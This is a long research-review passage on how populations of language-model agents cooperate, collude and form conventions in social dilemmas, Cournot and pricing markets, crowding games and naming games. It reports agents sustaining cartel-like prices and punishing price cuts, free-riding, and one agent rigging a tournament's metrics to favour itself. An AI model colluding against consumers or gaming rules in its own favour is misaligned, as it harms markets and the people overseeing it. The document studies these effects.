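Evolution among language-model agents can also preserve cooperation. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, 50 GPT-4o agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma on networks. Their strategies were written as prompts, which multiplied and mutated for 100 generations. Cooperation persisted on every network, but it was much more stable on some than on others.

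### Larger populations, same group size

A larger population can favour cooperation when group size stays the same. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, studied live agents in a different collective-risk game. Six players start with 40 units each and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the pool misses its target of 120 units (20 each if shared equally), a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with probability p.

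Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite almost always contributed exactly 20 units over the game. Qwen3-235B usually contributed 2 a round for nine rounds and then nothing. If one such Qwen agent joins five Geminis, the pool reaches 118 and misses the target. The agents then lose what they kept with probability p = 0.9, so each Gemini can expect to end with 2 units and the Qwen agent with 2.2. Six Geminis would have kept 20 each. The Qwen agent therefore leaves everyone worse off, including itself, but still has the highest expected payoff in its group.

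Huynh and colleagues used payoffs from such mixed groups to calculate which of five models would spread by imitation. When the whole population was a single group of six, imitation favoured Qwen. At p = 0.9, this selection cut the share of groups that met the target to 47%, compared with 76% if users chose their model at random. In a population of 30, where groups of six formed at random, imitation favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk, because some groups were all Gemini and their success raised its average payoff. The switch from Qwen to Gemini occurred with a population of only seven or eight agents, but it did not hold under weak selection or when certain models were missing from the comparison.

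Huynh and colleagues also describe an experiment by Celiktemel and colleagues (2026) in which agents' prompts evolved. The prompts ended in defection when selection acted on individual agents but stayed prosocial when it acted on groups.

The self-interest in these studies comes partly from the instructions. Huynh and colleagues included games with no catastrophe (p = 0), where contributing is only a loss. With a neutrally worded prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 still contributed an average of 18 of its 40 units, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed 19.9. When the prompt added that only the agent's own final cash payoff mattered, their averages fell to 0.3 and 1.4. Grok 4.20 contributed more than 36 units under both prompts. A society of agents left to their defaults might therefore be wasteful rather than selfish. Willis and colleagues worry that users will change those defaults when they see selfish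 agents earning more.

### Changing the rules

Willis and colleagues conclude that large deployments will need institutions to support cooperation, and suggest reputation systems, communication and limits on what agents can do. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared several institutions directly. They used six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, in four social dilemmas with two or three players, and told every agent to maximise its own points. In single-round games without an institution, all the models except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. The institutions were:

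- Repetition, in which the same players meet again with a probability of 0.8 after each round and see the last three rounds.
- Reputation, in which partners change every round but an agent sees its partner's recent record. In a fuller version, it also sees the records of that partner's earlier partners.
- Mediation, in which agents may hand their move to a mediator whose plan is public, for example "cooperate for everyone if all delegate, otherwise defect for those who did".
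- Contracts, in which agents agree on payments to one another that depend on what each of them does.

The agents designed the mediators and contracts themselves, each proposing one and then voting to choose among the proposals. In the results below, 0% is the payoff if everyone defects and 100% the payoff if everyone cooperates. The middle column converts the study's public goods payoffs to the same scale.

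| Institution | All four games | Three-player public goods | All four games, after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 3% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 33% | 99% |
| Reputation | 32% | 17% | – |
| Reputation, fuller record | 23% | 10% | – |
| Mediation | 70% | 47% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 88% | 100% |

Tewolde and colleagues proved that repetition, the fuller reputation system, mediation and contracts can all sustain cooperation in equilibrium, though the first two require sufficiently patient players. But universal defection also remains an equilibrium, and the models differed greatly in how often they escaped it. Reputation, which Willis and colleagues had suggested, did worst. Agents cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record.

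Contracts change the payoffs. In the three-player game, where the multiplier is 1.5, a contributor gets back half of its unit, so it would gain 0.5 by keeping the unit. If a contract makes each defector pay 0.3 to each of the other two players, a player loses 0.1 overall by defecting, and contributing becomes the best response. The contract requires no payments when everyone contributes.

The last column of the table comes from a simulation in which models with higher payoffs gain users, much as in the work of Willis and colleagues. Without an institution, this selection removed what little cooperation there was, but with repetition, mediation or contracts it made cooperation almost universal, because models that cooperated under those rules earned higher payoffs than models that didn't. Imitation spreads the strategies with the highest payoffs, so its effect on cooperation depends on the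 rules of the game.

This reply only partly answers the results for large groups. Groups of 64 failed in games that already repeated for 20 rounds, so repetition alone was not enough there, although a known last round weakens its effect. Tewolde and colleagues tested at most three players at a time, and a contract took effect only if every player accepted it. If each agent independently accepts with probability 0.95, three agents will all accept 86% of the time, but 64 agents will do so only 4% of the time. A mediator that cooperates only when everyone delegates to it has the same weakness. Larger groups would need rules that still work when a few agents refuse, but such rules give each agent a reason to refuse.

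Institutions also have costs, and *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) points out that most comparisons omit them. Bargaining may also be harder when the parties are less alike. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) reports that language-model agents perform poorly when their positions are unequal.

The option to punish lowered contributions in several of Bin Tareaf's models and slightly lowered them among Teo's Qwen 2.5 agents, whereas it raises people's final contributions by about twelve tokens. Most sizes of Qwen 2.5 punished high contributors more than low ones, and only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, punished mainly low contributors.

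*Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a market of 18 agents in which a mediator that guaranteed both sides of a trade did better than either costly sanctions or a court that checked complaints against a public ledger. It also reports that reasoning models in public goods games often avoided joining an institution that could punish them, and then free-rode. Agents sometimes build their own institutions, but these are not always fair. In an Anthropic experiment, agents settled a turf war with a performance tournament and the losers stood down, but the winner had chosen metrics that favoured itself.

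## Whether settled play is equilibrium play

The contracts and mediators that Tewolde and colleagues tested allowed cooperation to be an equilibrium. In most settled populations, nothing guarantees that it can be. Most studies of language-model agents also don't report the deviation gain, which is how much an agent could gain by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs, and which would show whether the agents are in equilibrium.

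If a pattern of play is stable even though an agent could gain by deviating alone, it is a non-equilibrium convention when agents follow it because others do. It is only a shared habit when they would play the same way whatever the others did.

### Measuring the deviation gain

The test takes one agent at a time. It holds the strategies of all the others fixed, finds the strategy that would earn this agent the most against them, and subtracts what the agent earns now. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) averages the result over all N players:

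average gain = (1/N) × Σ [best payoff available to player i − current payoff of player i].

In a large population this average can be tiny even when one agent has a lot to gain, so the largest individual gain is worth reporting too.

Testing for equilibrium in a repeated game means holding the other agents' strategies fixed, but their moves can still change. If they would punish a deviation, the deviating agent's later losses have to be subtracted from its immediate gain. Comparing an agent's move with the others' latest moves gives only the immediate gain, called the stage-game gain. If this is positive, the moves are not an equilibrium of the single round, but they may still be part of an equilibrium of the repeated game. Kang's convergence theorem compares only the moves that agents make, so it can't replace a test that accounts for their strategies.

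Estimates of how much a player could gain by switching actions tend to be too high when the record of play is short, because the action that looks best does so partly by luck. Foster avoided this bias in the lopsided matching-pennies game by choosing an opponent's action from half of a model's replies and scoring it on the other half. The opponent could earn between 16% (against Gemini 3.8 Flash) and 56% (against Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) more than its equilibrium payoff. When the models had a tool that supplied random numbers, the gain was below 14% against all six.

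### Two firms, then many

In a Cournot game, firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose the price at zero output is 120 above the cost of a unit, and each unit produced lowers the price by 1. A firm that produces q while its rivals produce r in total makes a profit of q(120 − q − r), and its best response is to produce (120 − r)/2.

With two firms, each produces 40 in equilibrium, since (120 − 40)/2 = 40, and earns 1,600. Their combined profit is highest when each produces 30 and earns 1,800. But if one firm produces 30, the other's best response is to produce 45 and earn 2,025. Since a firm can gain 225 by deviating, producing 30 each is not an equilibrium of a single round.

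Restraint can be an equilibrium of the repeated game. If the rival responds to cheating by producing 40 from then on, a firm that cheats gains 225 once and loses 200 in every later round. Restraint then holds if 225 ≤ 200 × δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 0.53, where δ is the discount factor. If the rival would keep producing 30, cheating is profitable however patient the firm is, but the two markets look identical until a firm cheats.

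With n firms in the market, the equilibrium output is 120/(n + 1) each, and the price is the same amount above cost. Total output approaches 120 and profits almost disappear. Restraint also becomes harder to sustain:

| Firms (n) | Equilibrium output each | Joint-profit output each | Profit each from restraint | Profit from cheating once | Patience needed (δ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 30 | 1,800 | 2,025 | 0.53 |
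| 9 | 12 | 6.7 | 400 | 1,111 | 0.74 |
| 99 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 36 | 918 | 0.96 |

A stable total output is weak evidence about what individual firms are doing. If two firms would each produce 40 in equilibrium, the total and the price are the same when one produces 60 and the other 20. But with the other's output unchanged, the larger firm could raise its profit from 2,400 to 2,500 by cutting its output to 50, and the smaller could raise its profit from 800 to 900 by expanding to 30.

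### Markets and shared networks

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had two Gemini Pro agents play this duopoly for ten rounds, with 15 in place of 120. The equilibrium output is then 5 each, and joint profit is highest when each produces 3.75. Both agents began at 5. One cut its output to 4 in round 2 and then to 3.75. The other followed, and by round 5 both were producing 3.75.

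They conclude that agents tend to cooperate when given the opportunity, but the agents' behaviour depended heavily on their instructions. Agents told to maximise their profit in the current round reached the Nash equilibrium. Agents told only to maximise their total profit changed their output slowly, and their final output depended on their starting output.

The cooperative prompt suggested a strategy to the agents as well as giving them an opportunity to cooperate. Yao and colleagues print the version for their other game, in which agents bid for shares of a network's capacity. It explained that everyone would gain if all bids fell together, and suggested signalling with a low bid, matching low bids and punishing high ones. Cooperation under such a prompt is good evidence that the agents can carry out a cooperative strategy, but weaker evidence that they would choose one themselves.

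In the bidding game, an agent that bids x against a partner's y receives 2x/(x + y) and pays x. In the stage-game equilibrium, both agents bid 0.5 and earn 0.5. If both bid 0.1, the shares stay the same and each earns 0.9. But an agent whose partner bids 0.1 could earn 1.21 by bidding about 0.35. Because deviating gains 0.31 in the stage game, low bids need some threat to sustain them.

Yao and colleagues tested for such a threat in the Cournot game by forcing one agent's partner to overproduce. In the units of the 120 example, the partner raised its output from 30 to 45, and the agent responded by producing 40. When the partner then cut its output to 20, the agent went back to 30. Cheating in the middle of the game therefore looks unprofitable. It gains the cheater 225 once, but each round of retaliation costs 200, and producing 20 to end the retaliation costs at least 400.

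Nobody can punish cheating in the last round, though. Ten rounds of restraint earn 18,000, and an agent that cheats only in the last round earns 225 more, a gain of about 1%. The agents did stop cooperating near the end. One raised its output to 4.5 in round 9, and in round 10 an agent produced 5.25, the exact best response to 4.5. Once both agents expect the last round to be competitive, the threat of retaliation no longer deters cheating in round 9 either. The earlier restraint is therefore a convention rather than an equilibrium of the ten-round game, like the ten rounds of cooperation between GPT-4 agents that Akata and colleagues observed. It could be an equilibrium if the agents made the same threats, were patient enough and did not know when the game would end.

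To explain the restraint, Yao and colleagues suggest that each agent maximises something other than its own profit:

V = own profit + θ × others' profits − (γ/2) × squared differences between its output and theirs.

Here θ measures concern for the other agents and γ measures dislike of unequal outputs. An agent with θ = 0 and γ = 0 plays the ordinary best response, and two similar agents with θ = 1 maximise their joint profit. If γ is zero, an agent that produces x when its partner produces y has θ = (15 − 2x − y)/y. The first cut, to 4 when the partner produces 5, gives θ = 0.4, and θ = 1 when both produce 3.75. In their model, θ shrinks as the rounds run out and collapses when a partner cheats.

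This formula describes the play well but hardly tests the explanation, because a new θ can be fitted to each new output. Deviation gains have to be calculated from the payoffs in the prompt, because almost any settled pattern is an equilibrium if the analyst can choose the agents' payoffs. For example, two agents with θ = 1 are in equilibrium if V is treated as their payoff.

Two other results further support the fairness account. When more than two agents played and saw only the total output, cooperation failed, although the total is all they need to calculate their own profit. When one agent valued the good much more than the other, both switched abruptly to something close to best responses.

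Restraint also appeared among five GPT-4 firms of unequal size in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026). The four largest produced less than their equilibrium output and the smallest produced more, which left prices 12 to 32% above the equilibrium level. The smallest firm's extra output may have been a good response, since a firm's best response rises by half a unit for every unit its rivals hold back. When the researchers switched every firm to best responses, output came within 1% of equilibrium in at most six steps, so the restraint came from the firms' decisions, not from a second equilibrium of the single round. These results don't show how the large firms would have reacted if one of them had expanded, so it is unclear whether the restraint was an equilibrium of the repeated game.

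The number of firms has roughly the effect predicted in the table. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) had copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B set prices in the same market for up to 1,000 rounds. Two firms took an average of 195 rounds to start colluding steadily, three took 208 and four took 542. Five firms did not reach steady collusion in any of ten runs.

### Paying a fair share at any risk

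The collective-risk game of Huynh and colleagues is easier to classify, because they worked out all its pure-strategy equilibria. Six players with 40 units each try to fill a pool of 120, and if they fail, they lose their savings with probability p. For any p below 1, either nobody contributes in equilibrium, or the pool reaches exactly 120 and nobody contributes more than 40p. The second kind of equilibrium exists only when p is at least one half. The same totals are equilibria of the full ten-round game, in which players can react to one another.

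Under the basic prompt, groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents split the cost equally at every level of risk. In 99.7% of cases an agent paid 2 units in each of the ten rounds. If the other five keep paying 20 each, an agent that pays nothing makes the pool fail and keeps its 40 units with probability 1 − p. The deviation gain from an equal split is therefore:

| Risk (p) | Average kept by paying 20 | Average kept by paying nothing | Deviation gain |
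|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 36 | 16 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 28 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 4 | 0 |

The same behaviour is an equilibrium when the risk is high but not when it is low, so the agents' success at high risk doesn't show that they were responding to the risk. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-235B also contributed almost the same amount at every level of risk. GPT-5.6 Luna contributed nothing when the risk (p) was 0 and about 20 at every other level. In the original experiment with people, groups reached the target half the time when p was 0.9 and never when it was 0.1.

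A very cautious player might prefer a sure 20 units to a 90% chance of 40, so the table shows a mistake only for agents whose goal is to maximise their average payoff. The basic prompt didn't give the agents a goal. But under a different prompt, which stated that only the agent's own cash mattered, Claude and Gemini still paid about 20 units at both low and high risk. Qwen paid less than before at both, 6.4 units when p was 0.1 and 10.1 when it was 0.9. Only GPT-5.6 Luna went from paying little at low risk (7.7 units) to paying a fair share at high risk (20.1). Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly answered correctly when asked, outside the game, whether paying or not paying earned more at a given risk, but their contributions under the basic prompt hardly changed with the risk.

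Qwen3-235B groups weren't in equilibrium at any level of risk. Their agents usually skipped the last payment, so the pool stopped at about 108, short of the target. If they had paid nothing from the start, they would have had the same chance of losing their savings and more to keep. At p = 0.9, an agent could have rescued the group by paying 30 units, which would have left it with 10 instead of an average of 2.2. This assumes the others would not have cut their payments in response, but a generous Grok 4.20 agent did help five Qwen agents reach the target in most games.

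Huynh and colleagues also had each model play with five scripted partners, so that they could calculate its exact best response. The models played that response in only 186 of 1,000 games, and in all 186 it was to pay the fair share. The models did react to their partners, whose behaviour explained 69 to 92% of the variation in contributions for four of the five models. Risk explained at most 5% for those four, whereas it would explain half of the variation for a perfect best responder.

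The models mostly reacted too slowly or too weakly. With partners who never contributed, Gemini contributed 13.6 units before the target was out of reach, then stopped. Qwen contributed 17.8 units before that point and another 12.1 afterwards, when no belief about its partners could justify contributing. The equal split at low risk therefore looks more like a shared habit than a convention.

### Contributions that don't move

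Teo found a similar habit in Qwen 2.5 models, which reason to a fixed depth. In the level-k terms Teo uses, a level-0 player doesn't reason about the others, a level-1 player plays the best response to level 0, a level-2 player plays the best response to level 1, and so on. People often revise their level as they watch others play.

In Teo's four-player public goods games, agents' average contributions rose by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens a round, depending on model size, while people's fell by 0.91. Each contributed token returns only 0.4 to its contributor, so an agent gains 0.6 for every token it keeps in the last round.

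In earlier rounds, the gain depends on how the others would react. Teo measured these reactions separately, by telling a model the others' average contribution and asking for its own. For each extra token in that average, the largest model (32 billion parameters) contributed 0.47 to 0.70 tokens more, much like people who match others' contributions. The 1.5-billion-parameter model contributed at most 0.23 more.

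Even the strongest of these reactions is too weak to make contributing worthwhile. An agent that keeps one token gains 0.6. If all three partners follow the average of the others at a rate of 0.70, they will then contribute about 1.3 fewer tokens in total over later rounds, which reduces the agent's payoff by only about 0.53. The steady contributions are therefore not an equilibrium, with or without a known last round.

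The 32-billion-parameter model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end, so it responded to the type of game. Larger models may also respond to an announced last round, since Teo notes that the ones Affonso tested defect in that round.

### Crowding games and coin tosses

In crowding games, an agent does well by choosing what the others don't. The simplest is the minority game, in which an odd number of agents each pick side A or side B, and those on the less crowded side win a point while the rest lose one. Eleven agents might settle into any of these patterns:

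- Five always pick A and six always pick B. None can gain by switching, because a sixth agent on side A would make it the majority. This is an equilibrium.
- All eleven toss coins. This is also an equilibrium, since neither side is a better bet than the other.
- All eleven pick the same side, and all switch every round. Everyone always loses, and any one agent could always win by doing the opposite.

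Side A averages 5 or 5.5 agents in all three cases, so we need the spread to distinguish them. Researchers usually report σ²/N, the variance of the difference in size between the two sides, divided by the number of agents. When the average difference is close to zero, this is about the mean squared difference per agent, which is 0.09 in the first case, 1 in the second and 11 in the third. Moro's *The Minority Game* reports that simulations with simple rule-following agents always average an even split, but the spread can be well below or far above the level that coin-tossing would produce, depending on the agents' memory length and the population size.

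*Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) ran the game with eleven language-model agents that saw the last three winning sides. Eleven copies of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a spread of 1.00 and lost an average of 0.26 points a round. Coin tossers would lose 0.25, so this population was very close to an equilibrium. Eleven copies of the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro had a spread of 2.59 and lost an average of 0.40 a round.

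The Pro agents did worse because they tended to choose alike. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) shows that if every pair of agents has a correlation of ρ, the spread is 1 + (N − 1)ρ times what independent agents would produce. Chong and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.16, which gives a spread 2.6 times that of independent agents for eleven agents, and would give one 161 times as large for 1,001.

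A correlation of 0.16 would result if every agent favoured the same side and picked it 70% of the time. An agent that identified that side and chose the other would then win about 85% of rounds and gain roughly 1.1 points a round. The Pro population was therefore not in equilibrium, although the estimate comes from only two runs of 50 scored rounds.

Mori and Johnson's own experiments had three or four agents sharing a limited resource. In the main comparison, four agents each decided whether to request one of two units. Small models such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku overloaded the system in 53.8% of rounds, and larger ones such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 72.5%. Agents deciding by coin toss would overload it in 31.25% of rounds. The runs also differed in the agents' personalities and how much randomness the researchers added, so model size may not explain the gap.

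Overload doesn't by itself show that the agents responded badly, because a population can overload the system in every round without any agent having a reason to change. Agents won a point for requesting when there was room or for staying out when there wasn't, and otherwise lost one. Under this rule, two requests and three requests are both equilibria. If one of three requesters withdraws, the overload ends, and that agent still loses a point because it stayed out when there was room.

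Coin tossing, by contrast, is not an equilibrium here. Against three coin tossers, an agent that requests wins half the time and one that stays out wins one time in eight. If all four agents use the same probability, the equilibrium is to request about 65% of the time, which overloads the system in 57% of rounds, close to the small models' figure. Mori and Johnson chose coin tossing as a standard of safety and point out that it need not maximise payoffs. We can't tell from the overload rates whether either group was in equilibrium. Counting how often two, three or four agents made requests would help, since four requests are never an equilibrium of the single round. Data on how each agent responded to the recent history would also help.

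The largest of these populations, with 20 GPT-4o agents, is the hardest to classify. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (Takata, Masumori and Ikegami, 2025), the agents walked around a grid, talked to their neighbours and could enter a bar that became uncomfortable with 12 or more inside. Attendance settled slightly above 12 in all ten runs.

Twenty agents who each went with probability 0.6 would also average 12, and attendance would usually be within about two of that. But this comparison puts the agents at a disadvantage, because they moved one square at a time and couldn't leave a crowded bar immediately. More importantly, the prompt gave them no goal or points, so there is no deviation gain to measure. If only comfort mattered, everyone in a crowded bar would gain by leaving, but 42.4% of the actions there were to stay put. If company mattered too,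 staying could be a best response. When Takata and colleagues replaced the bar with a library, the agents stopped gathering in groups before they went in, so some of their preferences seem to have come from the word "bar".

### Forcing a deviation

When the payoffs are known but the other agents' reactions aren't, the best test is to make one agent deviate and observe the response. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, did this in simulated markets where two firms set prices. They copied a running market, including the agents' histories and the future random numbers, and forced one firm in the copy to cut its price for a single round. Comparing the two markets shows how the rival responds and whether the cut is profitable. A rival that only maximises its current profit will also follow part of a price cut, so a response counts as punishment only if it goes beyond that.

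Their clearest result comes from Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model that they trained by reinforcement learning against two scripted rivals, one that copied the model's last price and one that kept undercutting it. When each trained model then played a copy of itself, both pairs charged about twice their cost and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. In the first pair, neither firm reacted when the other cut its price by 10%, and the cut earned the cheating firm an extra 39% of one round's competitive profit. In the second pair, the other firm matched the cut in full, and the cheating firm lost 18%.

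The first pair had a shared habit, while the second had a convention because each firm's price depended on the other's. Neither was in equilibrium, and in the second pair, price cuts of up to 5% were still profitable. Only four of the nine training runs against the undercutting rival produced a pair that made a 10% cut unprofitable.

Punishment was rare among models Tran and Yu prompted but didn't train. Of nine pricing agents, only GPT-5.2 punished a price cut, and it reached cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions. Several others wrote about price wars or retaliation but never retaliated. This is a reason for caution about the fairness Yao and colleagues found in their agents' written reasoning, though the deviation they forced is stronger evidence.

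The same test would settle the question for the five GPT-4 firms. A researcher would copy the market, make one of the large firms expand to its best response, and check whether the others also expanded and left it worse off than if it had not changed. One forced round may not be enough, since some strategies punish only large or repeated deviations. In a population of a thousand agents paired at random, punishment may also come from strangers after defection has spread from partner to partner for ten rounds or more, so the copies would have to run at least that long.

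## How population size changes which convention wins

Ashery and colleagues measured collective bias in populations of 24 agents. Flint and colleagues, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in August 2026, measured how this bias changes with population size. A small population can settle on either word, but a large one that reaches agreement settles on the same word every time, and this may not be the word that agents prefer on their own.

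### Replacing the model with a table

Live agents are too expensive for this kind of study. A population round here consists of N meetings, and each meeting needs two answers, so a single run with 10,000 agents and 20 rounds would take 400,000 model calls. But an agent in the naming game sees only the rules and its last five meetings. With two words, a meeting can go four ways (either word from the agent and either word from its partner), so the number of possible memories is

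1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365,

where the terms count memories of zero to five meetings. Flint and colleagues gave the model each of these memories once and recorded how likely it was to choose each word. The resulting table is the stored policy. A simulated agent looks up its memory in the table, picks a word with the listed probabilities and updates its memory, without any further model calls. This made it possible to run each combination of model, word pair and population size 1,000 times. The method works only when there are few words. With ten, there would be about 10 billion possible memories.

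The probabilities come from the scores that a model gives to every possible next piece of text. Since the word comes before the reason, it always appears at the same place in the reply. Flint and colleagues kept the scores of the two allowed words, w₁ and w₂, and converted them:

probability of word 1 = e^(w₁/T) / (e^(w₁/T) + e^(w₂/T)).

T is the temperature, set to 0.5. Compared with a temperature of 1, this squares the odds, so a preference of 3 to 1 becomes 9 to 1. The main findings also held at other temperatures. Because the table records the model's immediate choice, it can't represent a model that reasons at length before answering, as many newer ones do.

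To check the method, Flint and colleagues gave Phi-4 each of the 64 possible memories of exactly three meetings, with the words "his" and "her", and had it answer 1,000 times per memory. The answers differed significantly from the table at the 5% level for four memories. Chance would produce about three such differences, and in all four cases the answers favoured the same word as the table. They also ran populations of live agents, using two word pairs for Phi-4 and one for Llama 3.1, and the winners closely matched those in the simulations. Each comparison used 50 live runs for Phi-4 or 20 for Llama, which is enough to detect a large error in the tables but not a small one. The same check with 10,000 agents would be too expensive.

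### Preferences amplified, created and reversed

The simulations used four models from 2024 and early 2025: Qwen's QwQ-32B, Microsoft's Phi-4, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. The eleven word pairs, such as man/woman and old/young, came from a benchmark of social stereotypes. The words don't refer to anything in the game, and agents only have to choose the same word as each other.

In populations of 24, interaction changed the agents' initial preferences in three ways, all of which appeared with both Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o:

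- Agents leaned towards "Mexican" over "American", and populations chose it even more often than individual agents did.
- Agents had no preference between "White" and "African", but populations favoured "African".
- Agents leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but populations favoured "gay".

In the version of the minimal naming game that Flint and colleagues used for comparison, an agent that knows both words picks one with a fixed probability, so the population can amplify a slight preference but can't create or reverse one. A language-model agent's preference instead depends on what it remembers. Phi-4 populations came closest to the simple model, but even they departed strongly from it for five of the eleven word pairs.

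The strength of the bias also differed between the four models. Llama 3.1 populations chose the same word almost every time for each pair, while GPT-4o populations had only mild biases. With "her" and "his", agents of all four models had nearly identical first preferences, but QwQ-32B and Phi-4 populations settled on "her" and the other two on "his". An agent's first choice was therefore a poor predictor of which word a population of its copies would settle on.

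Flint and colleagues call these effects "collective misalignment", meaning a gap between what agents prefer individually and what they choose as a group. In AI safety, misalignment usually means a conflict with human values or intentions. The researchers take no position on which word should win, and by their definition a population that exactly reproduced its members' stereotypes would not be misaligned.

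### From three agents to a thousand

As populations grew, their collective preference became stronger for every model and word pair. These are the results for GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African":

| Agents (N) | Runs that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

The outcome stopped varying at a population of two agents for Llama 3.1 with "short" and "tall", whereas some variation remained up to about 10,000 agents for QwQ-32B with "Black" and "White".

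Population size can also change which word has the advantage. Individual Llama 3.1 agents prefer "straight" to "gay", and this preference reverses only in populations of six or more. NERDS (2026), a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, wrote when announcing the study that populations can reach opposite outcomes "for no other reason than that one group is bigger".

The agents do not behave differently in larger populations. The simulation uses the same table at every size, so the change must come from how their choices combine. In other designs, the agents' behaviour can change with population size. For example, *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports that when agents see the opinions of the whole population, their own bias tends to weaken as the group grows from 20 to 500.

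Flint and colleagues also tried a version in which agents gave each other short reasons for their choices. Neutral agents still produced biased populations, and the bias still grew with population size. The researchers have not yet established whether reversals also occur in this version.

### Why luck matters less in large populations

A hypothetical agent that remembers only its last meeting shows how population size can reverse a preference. Its first word is A 40% of the time and B otherwise. It repeats its word after a match, but after a mismatch it picks A 55% of the time, whichever word it said before.

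Two such agents settle on A in only about 45% of runs, because they often match on their first choices, which favour B. In a large population, mismatches matter more. After one agent says A and the other says B, the two say A a total of 1.1 times on average at their next meetings. Each mismatch therefore adds 0.1 to the expected number of agents saying A, while matches change nothing, so A takes over even though most agents started with B.

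In any single mismatch, luck matters much more than A's small average gain, since the two agents may next say A twice, once or not at all. But the gain grows in proportion to the number of mismatches, while the effect of luck grows only with the square root of that number. A has gained 1 on average after 10 mismatches, give or take 2.2, and 100 after 1,000, give or take 22.

Flint and colleagues' simulations fit this explanation. Small populations agree within a few rounds on whichever word gets ahead early, so their choices reflect the agents' first preferences. At intermediate sizes, some runs finish quickly while others stay mixed for a long time. As populations grow further, runs that end on the weak word take longer than runs that end on the strong one, until populations are so large that no runs end on the weak word. The usual time to consensus grows only with the logarithm of population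 size.

Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, found the same change in a simpler game without rewards, where one agent says a word and another adds it to its memory. When GPT-4o agents chose between "Dog" and "Cat", the winner varied among populations of 8, but "Cat" won consistently among populations of 800. Tanaka calls the effect of chance "memetic drift", after the genetic drift that can spread a neutral mutation, and derives an approximate formula for how often a word wins when agents start out undecided:

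probability of winning ≈ 1 / (1 + e^(−mNh/α)).

Bias begins to outweigh chance when the number of agents, N, is around α/(mh), where α is how far one message moves the listener, m is the number of words in each message, and h is the speaker's bias towards the word. With single-word messages, α = 0.2 and h = 0.01, that happens at about 20 agents. If agents react more strongly to each message, the population must be larger for bias to outweigh chance, because a single chance word choice has more influence.

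The formula correctly predicts that larger populations of Flint and colleagues' agents are more likely to settle on the favoured word, but it overestimates how much the odds rise. It implies that making a population ten times larger raises the odds of the favoured word winning to the tenth power. GPT-4o's odds for "African" were about 2.6 to 1 with 10 agents, so they should have been more than 10,000 to 1 with 100 agents, but they were about 52 to 1. This limits how far the formula can be carried over, but it doesn't undermine Tanaka's own tests, because the two games differ in their rewards and in what agents remember.

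### The mean-field equation

For very large populations, Flint and colleagues ignore luck altogether and follow the share of agents in each memory state. Their rate equation is

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j).

- xₖ is the share of agents whose memory is in state k, one of the 1,365 possibilities.
- t is time, measured so that each agent has one meeting per unit on average.
- −xₖ represents agents leaving state k, since each meeting replaces an agent's memory with an updated one.
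- xᵢxⱼ is the chance that a randomly chosen agent has memory i and its partner has memory j.
- Pₖ(i, j) is the chance that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting a partner with memory j. The double sum therefore counts all the ways of arriving in state k.

The stored policy determines Pₖ(i, j). Let q(i) be the chance that an agent with memory i says the first word. Both agents say it with probability q(i)q(j), only the agent with memory i says it with probability q(i)(1 − q(j)), and the probabilities of the other two outcomes are calculated the same way. Each outcome leads to exactly one new memory, which adds the latest meeting and, if the old memory was full, drops the oldest.

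For the invented agents with a memory of one meeting, the whole system reduces to a single equation. If p is the chance that a randomly chosen agent says A, then

dp/dt = 0.1 × p(1 − p).

The factor p(1 − p) reflects how often agents mismatch, and 0.1 is the gain per mismatch. A fixed point is a state in which p does not change on average. Here the fixed points are p = 0 (everyone says B) and p = 1 (everyone says A). A fixed point is stable if the population returns to it after a small disturbance. Universal A is stable because p rises again whenever it falls slightly below 1, while universal B is unstable because A spreads through the population once a few agents say it.

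In the full model, universal agreement on a word is a fixed point only if an agent that remembers nothing but that word always repeats it. To test whether a fixed point is stable, Flint and colleagues calculated how fast small disturbances grow or shrink. This rate, called the largest eigenvalue, is negative if the fixed point is stable and positive if it is unstable.

Often consensus on either word is stable, and the outcome depends on where the population starts. As another invented example, suppose each agent follows the majority of the last three words it heard, except that after hearing B twice and A once it still says A 20% of the time. Both kinds of consensus are then stable. The population moves towards universal A if more than 29% of remembered words are A, and towards universal B if less than 29% are. These two ranges of starting points are the basins of attraction of A and B.

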